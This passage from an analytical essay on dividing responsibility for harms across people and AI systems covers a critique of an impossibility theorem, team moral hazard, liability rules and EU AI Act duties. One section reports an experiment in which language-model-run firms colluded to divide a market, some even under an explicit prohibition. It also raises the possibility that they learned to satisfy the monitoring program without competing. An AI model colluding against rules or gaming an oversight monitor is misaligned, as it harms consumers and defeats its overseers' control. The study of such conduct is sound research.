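Some of the reported figures don't match the description of the experiments either. In another test, the paper reports that networks of three people and two highly autonomous AI agents exceed the threshold 6.9% of the time when the minimum share is 0.01. With the stated settings, a person and an AI agent form a loop of two in 82% of networks, which sets the threshold at 0.5. Both AI agents have a compound autonomy above 0.5 in 74% of networks. Because these scores are independent of the graph, at least 60% of networks should exceed the threshold. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though the public code may.

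### Weaker conditions

Tibebu considers several ways to relax the conditions, such as letting the shares add up to a number γ below 1, which raises the threshold to 1 − γ/n. If the trading firm accepts that 10% stays unassigned, γ is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.700. Tibebu regards this option as second best, because an observer may be unable to tell a framework that leaves some responsibility unassigned from one that failed to find the responsible people.

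That risk is real, but an investigation could reduce it by recording why a share is unassigned. In the die example, luck explains the missing five sixths. Under completeness, no share can go to luck, because only members can have shares. The paper also cites joint liability in support of full allocation. But if each defendant can owe the whole amount, the liabilities add up to more than 1, so joint liability works on a different principle from dividing responsibility into shares.

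Another option is to require a causal contribution only from the collective, so that a member could have a share of responsibility without having individually affected the outcome. Tibebu associates this idea with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics and writes that it makes the impossibility "dissolve entirely", but the paper's other assumptions prevent that. Under one of them, faithfulness, a member can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if its own action affects that outcome. Members with no causal effect therefore have zero foresight, so the foreseeability bound still limits their share to zero and the deficit remains.

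Faithfulness is a strange assumption, since people routinely foresee things they cannot affect. The paper violates it when it tries to show that the four conditions are independent, by describing a member with a foresight of 0.4 and no causal effect. Without faithfulness, the relaxed condition could fill the deficit, but partly by giving shares of responsibility to bystanders who only foresaw the outcome. A more natural solution would be to hold the collective itself responsible, which would require a rule for what the collective, as distinct from its members, can foresee.

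Tibebu also considers a limit on the group's total responsibility, based on what the members could foresee if they pooled their knowledge. The paper claims that an impossibility still holds at some higher threshold, because in a feedback loop the effects of individual members do not add up to the total effect.

### Does feedback make individual effects non-additive?

The separate effects of individuals often don't add up to their joint effect, even without feedback. When all three housing officers open the late files, they prevent more wrongful refusals than the sum of their separate effects, although no feedback loop operates within a single month's cases. This is because they decide by majority vote, so the effect of each officer's vote depends on how the others vote.

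Effects can also be additive in a network with feedback. Suppose an officer passes information to one program, which passes it to a second, which passes it back to the officer. Each adds half of any change it receives to its own output. The table shows the eventual effect of raising each member's output by one unit from outside.

| Member that receives the push | Change in the second program's output |
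|---|---|
| Officer | 0.286 |
| First program | 0.571 |
| Second program | 1.143 |
| All three at once | 2.000 |

In a linear model, the three separate effects add up exactly to the joint effect. Tibebu uses a linear loop to try to prove that they don't, and gives a formula for the part of an outcome's probability that individual effects leave unexplained. The formula is b₁b₂b₃/(1 − b₁b₂b₃), where b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the strengths of the loop's three links. When each strength is 0.9, the formula gives 2.69, which cannot be part of a probability because it is greater than 1. The formula instead measures how much the loop amplifies a change.

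Feedback may still cause interactions when members respond in jumps. For example, if automatic sales start only once a price has fallen by a certain amount, two traders' orders can together start a collapse that neither would have started alone.

The legal scholars Beckers and Teubner, in *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?*, reach a conclusion like Tibebu's, but without a theorem. They argue that human and algorithmic actions can be so intertwined that no linear connection remains between those actions and the collective that emerges, and that individual accountability then fails. This may fairly describe what courts face when they lack the evidence to separate contributions. But non-linearity doesn't by itself prevent a complete division, since the Shapley value assigns the whole of a joint effect to individual members even when their separate effects interact.

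The defensible part of the theorem is about foresight. Autonomous software can make an outcome harder to predict for everyone who affects it, and if we accept the foreseeability bound, some responsibility may not belong to anyone. An auditor could estimate the unassigned share without measuring autonomy, by asking how likely the outcome was given what each member did and knew. If three members of a trading loop could have foreseen a crash with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and nobody else affected it, 20% of the responsibility would be unassigned. That share could shrink if the developer had known more than the traders, or if the managers had ignored a warning.

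Feedback matters when an investigator measures causes. In the loop of three, a push to the first program changes the second program's output by 0.5 at first. An eighth of each change then comes back around the loop, so the effect grows to 0.571. An investigator who replays the incident with everyone else's behaviour held fixed would miss that growth. With links of strength 0.9, the same replay would show an effect of 0.9, although the effect eventually reaches 3.3.

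## How rules can hold a whole group answerable

To blame someone for Ms Duran's refusal, we ask what that person did, knew and could have done instead. A rule that makes people pay for future refusals is meant to change what they do next. A manager who has since retired may deserve blame for the overcrowded schedule, but fining him won't help next month's applicants. The council may have had a good excuse last year, but if it has to pay for every wrongful refusal from now on, it may find the money for more staff. Such a rule is possible even in a responsibility void, where no individual is to blame for the past.

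When members of a group share the loss from a joint failure, each bears only part of the harm that their own carelessness adds.

### Holmström's theorem

Bengt Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied this problem for teams whose members share what they produce. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, restates the first part of the argument and fills in the proof. Member i chooses an effort aᵢ, which costs that member vᵢ(aᵢ). The team's output is worth x, which rises with each member's effort. Others can observe x but not the individual efforts, so each member's pay sᵢ(x) can depend only on x. The payments add up to x.

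For smooth payment rules, the proof takes three steps:

- Effort is efficient when a little more from any member adds as much to output as it costs that member: ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′.
- Self-interested members stop where the extra effort costs them as much as it adds to their own pay: sᵢ′ × ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′.
- Both equations hold only if sᵢ′ = 1, which means that each member gains a full pound whenever output rises by a pound. But the payments add up to x, so the sᵢ′ add up to 1. With two or more members, they can't all equal 1.

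A bonus for reaching a target is not a smooth rule, so Border gives a more general proof. Suppose everyone works efficiently, and one member considers slacking just enough to cut output by £1. This saves the slacker about £1 of effort, so the rule must cut the slacker's pay by at least that much. Nobody can tell who slacked, so the rule must cut every member's pay by about £1. In a team of ten, total pay must therefore fall by about £10, but there is only £1 less to share out.

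This result assumes that individual effort cannot be observed but, unlike Tibebu's accountability theorem, assumes nothing about autonomy or feedback. Most ways around the result involve sending money outside the group or finding out what each member did.

### A penalty that leaves the group

Suppose efficient effort costs each of three members £10 and together they produce £60. Each member gets £20 if output reaches £60, and nothing if it falls short. Slacking saves a member at most £10 and loses them £20, so nobody gains by being the only one to slack. The rule works because the payments no longer have to add up to the output. Holmström concludes that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers have an advantage over partnerships that divide all output among their workers.

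Somebody outside the team has to take the money when output falls short. Otherwise, as Rasmusen (1987) points out in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, the members would all prefer to abandon the contract and share what they had produced. An outsider with a claim to the money has a reason to object, but also a reason to hope that the team fails. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) argue in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* that the outsider's interest in failure can make the arrangement lose credibility. They use this to explain why firms more often pay for supervision, even though a group penalty looks cheaper.

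Enforcers can also take bribes. *Corruption under moral hazard* models a tax collector whom taxpayers can pay to suppress a report. Enough investigations, high rewards and steep penalties can eliminate bribery, but some bribery remains when the law limits rewards and penalties.

A member who expects a colleague to slack expects to lose the £20 anyway, and so might as well slack too. The model also assumes that output depends only on effort, but a housing office can miss its target through bad luck, and the penalty then falls on people who all did their work.

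Rasmusen found that a team whose members dislike risk may not need an outsider. If output falls short, a "scapegoat" contract punishes one member chosen at random and gives the money to the others. A "massacre" contract punishes everyone except one randomly chosen member, who gets everything. The money stays in the team either way. If the possible loss or the dislike of risk is large enough, each member works to avoid the gamble, so in theory the team never has to carry out the punishment. The massacre contract works in a wider range of cases because it is riskier.

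### A developer, a council and an officer

The same problem arises when several parties can prevent a harm. In an invented case, wrongful refusals cause £120,000 of harm a year if nobody takes precautions. The developer of the language model, the council that deploys it and Adler, who uses it, can each take one precaution, and the effects add up.

| Party | Precaution | Yearly cost | Harm prevented |
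|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test drafts against real payslips | £20,000 | £50,000 |
| Council | Reserve time for late files | £15,000 | £40,000 |
| Adler | Check every income figure | £5,000 | £12,000 |

Each precaution is worth its cost. If all three parties act, £18,000 of harm remains and the precautions cost £40,000, for a total of £58,000.

Under several liability, each party pays only its own share of the harm. If the shares are equal, testing would cost the developer £20,000 and save it £16,667, so it does not test. The council and Adler skip their precautions for the same reason. No other split would make all three act, because the developer needs a share above 40%, the council one above 37.5% and Adler one above 41.7%, and these add up to 119%.

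Under joint and several liability, an applicant can collect the full amount from any one of the three, who can then recover the others' shares. When everyone can pay, each pays a third, as before, and nobody takes care. The rule makes a difference when some can't pay. If only the council has money, applicants recover just a third of their losses under several liability, but under joint and several liability the council has to cover the full loss. The council then has a reason to reserve time for late files.

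A party under strict liability pays for all the harm, whether or not it was at fault. In the table, "total cost" means the remaining harm plus the cost of precautions.

| Rule | Who takes care | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, equal shares | nobody | £120,000 | £120,000 |
| Joint and several, all can pay | nobody | £120,000 | £120,000 |
| Joint and several, only the council can pay | council | £80,000 | £95,000 |
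| Strict liability on the council | council | £80,000 | £95,000 |
| Strict liability on the developer | developer | £70,000 | £90,000 |
| Strict liability on the council, with enforceable contracts | all three | £18,000 | £58,000 |
| Each party pays for all the harm | all three | £18,000 | £58,000 |

Contracts help because a council that bears the whole loss would gain by paying the developer to test the drafts and Adler to check the figures. The council must be able to verify that they did so, which may be easier with Adler, its own employee, than with a software company.

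In the last row, applicants receive compensation once and a public fund keeps the other two payments, so the fund collects £2 for every £1 of harm. It could secretly pay the developer £40,000 to skip the tests. The developer would save £20,000 in testing and owe £50,000 more in damages, so with the bribe it would gain £10,000. The fund would collect an extra £100,000 and gain £60,000 after paying the bribe.

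A court could also check whether each party took care and charge only those who skipped their precaution, in equal shares if several did. A developer that was alone in skipping its precaution would then save £20,000 but owe £68,000. With these numbers, each party does better by taking care whatever the others do, and no money has to leave the group. This is consistent with Holmström's theorem because the court can see what each party did. But the court needs good records, and when everyone has been careful, applicants bear the remaining £18,000.

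### Members who could do nothing

Suppose the council cuts the whole office's bonus after each wrongful refusal. Cole voted for Ms Duran and loses money anyway. So does a trainee who has no vote and never saw the file. If the penalty expresses blame, it is unjust to both.

The usual reply is that group penalties give members a reason to monitor one another and redesign the group. Cole can't outvote two colleagues, but could ask them to explain their refusals, or could propose that officers record a verdict before opening the draft. Pettit's case for blaming groups relies on a similar effect.

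This reply works for Cole but not for the trainee, because a penalty cannot improve the conduct of a member who has no way to see errors, report them or change a procedure. The council could exempt the trainee without weakening the incentive for anyone else. A broad exemption is risky, though, because officers could avoid the penalty by arranging not to know what their colleagues are doing.

Group penalties can also discourage honesty. If the whole office loses its bonus whenever an error comes to light, Cole's colleagues have a reason to press Cole to keep quiet. A smaller penalty for errors that the office itself reports would reduce this pressure.

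A fine does not directly affect a language model, which owns nothing. It can influence the company that operates the model, or the model's behaviour if the model is instructed to earn money and told about the fine. The alternative is to restrict what the model can do.

### Institutions as roles, permissions and sanctions

Computer scientists have long modelled institutions in a form that software can enforce. Such a model lists the roles, the actions each role permits or requires, what counts as evidence of a violation, and the consequences. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) call their version a governance graph. Its nodes are the standings a member can have, such as "active" or "suspended", and its arrows are the permitted changes between them.

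A common format for the rules has six parts. In the housing office, one rule might be that officers (who) must (duty) open (action) the file (object) before they vote to refuse (condition), or else the refusal is void (consequence). The office could enforce this rule with penalties or build it into its software, which would not accept a refusal until the officer had opened the file.

Boer and Sileno argue in *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018, since revised) that any AI system with serious social effects already distributes powers and duties, whether or not its designers intended this. Such a system also determines who can see which information, who has to prove what, and who can contest a decision. For example, if the office presumes that drafts are correct, Ms Duran has to prove that the model misread her payslip; otherwise, the office has to check whether it did.

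How well such rules work may depend little on how well the members reason. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) describes a simulated mining settlement in which a central ledger checks every attempted action against the state of the world. When the researchers fed the inhabitants false information, those who trusted it attempted 5,455 invalid actions, and the ledger refused them all. The settlement's tribunal, which used fixed rules to find the causes of mine collapses, was less reliable, blaming innocent parties in 44 of 107 verdicts on real sabotage. After the researchers added a rule that made it look again when a warning sign had appeared suddenly, that number fell to 4, and correct verdicts rose from 35 to 75. These results come from one simulated world, in which no capable agent was looking for a way around the rules.

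### Fining language models that divide a market

In a companion paper, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether a governance graph can reduce collusion between firms run by language models. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms each make two products, and each has lower costs for a different one. Both can earn more if each stops making the product that the other makes more cheaply.

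The researchers replicated an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, whose numbers illustrate this. Each product's price is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity, and a unit costs 40 to make in one firm and 50 in the other. If the firms compete, the equilibrium price is 63.3, at which each earns 1,444 per round and neither can gain by changing only its own output. If they divide the market, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800.

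The researchers give a condition for deterring this:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that the institution detects and punishes the collusion, S is the expected loss from punishment, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, Δπ is 356. The lowest fine in the experiment is 630, or 35% of a firm's profit. That fine alone would deter collusion only if p were at least 56%.

The experiment compared three conditions:

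- **Ungoverned:** the models received an instruction to maximise profit and no rules about competition.
- **Constitutional:** the instructions also prohibited collusion and market division, with no enforcement beyond a warning that somebody might be monitoring.
- **Institutional:** a program watched the firms' output for signs of market division. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of profit, then a temporary suspension. Each firm saw its own status and its rival's, along with advice on how to recover its standing.

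GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, giving six pairings with 15 runs each per condition. The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how far firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with competitive play. A complete division of the market in the example above would score 4, or "severe".

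| | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs graded 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The average grade fell in all six pairings under the institutional condition. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It took action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the threat alone was rarely enough to make the firms comply from the start.

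Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions do not reliably bind models under pressure to make a profit. The average result supports this, but the models responded differently. When each played against a copy of itself, the prohibition lowered Grok-4 Fast's grade from 3.20 to 2.40 and raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60. The researchers tested only one wording of the prohibition.

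The enforced rules clearly changed behaviour, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. Firms in the institutional condition also received regular feedback and advice to diversify across products. A version with the same notices but no fines would show how much the fines mattered. The program also monitored specialisation and market dominance, the same things the collusion grade measures, so firms could have learned to satisfy the monitor without lowering prices. The fall in profit doesn't show whether prices fell, because the researchers attribute it partly to the fines themselves.

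The penalties applied to each firm separately, even though dividing a market takes two firms. In one GPT-5 Mini run, the second firm faced a 100% penalty rate while the first was in good standing. The researchers acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds, and propose tests with three or more firms and with open communication.

### How the EU AI Act divides duties

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. One organisation can be both. For example, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a company that puts its own brand on a chatbot takes on a provider's transparency duties.

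The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left much of the Act in place. The table combines the dates from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the division of roles from Data Protection Report, and the two new prohibitions from Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
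|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned practices, such as social scoring | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Support staff in learning about AI | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, since revised |
| Document general-purpose models and summarise their training content | Model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose deepfakes and the use of emotion recognition | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
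| Mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before August |
| Avoid AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |
| Meet the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
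| Meet the rules for high-risk systems in products, such as medical devices | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

Every duty except the last two therefore applies by early December 2026. The postponed rules include the requirement that deployers assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although a separate provision applies to public authorities. This gives providers a reason to avoid major changes to older systems, even changes that would make them safer.

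Duties of this kind resemble the court's fault rule in the numerical case. A regulator checks what each party did and can fine it before anyone suffers harm, so nobody has to divide the harm into shares. For banned practices, the fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a large fine S deters little when p is small. National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but according to Data Protection Report, enforcement can begin only where a country has set up its authority.

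Role-based duties can also miss harm that arises between roles. Suppose the housing office were in the EU. The language model's developer could document its error rate, the recommender's operator could document its ranking method, and the council could use both as instructed. Ms Duran might still lose her home because her case had both a faulty draft and a late slot in the queue. Neither supplier can see the other's product in use, so a duty to test the two together would have to fall on the council.
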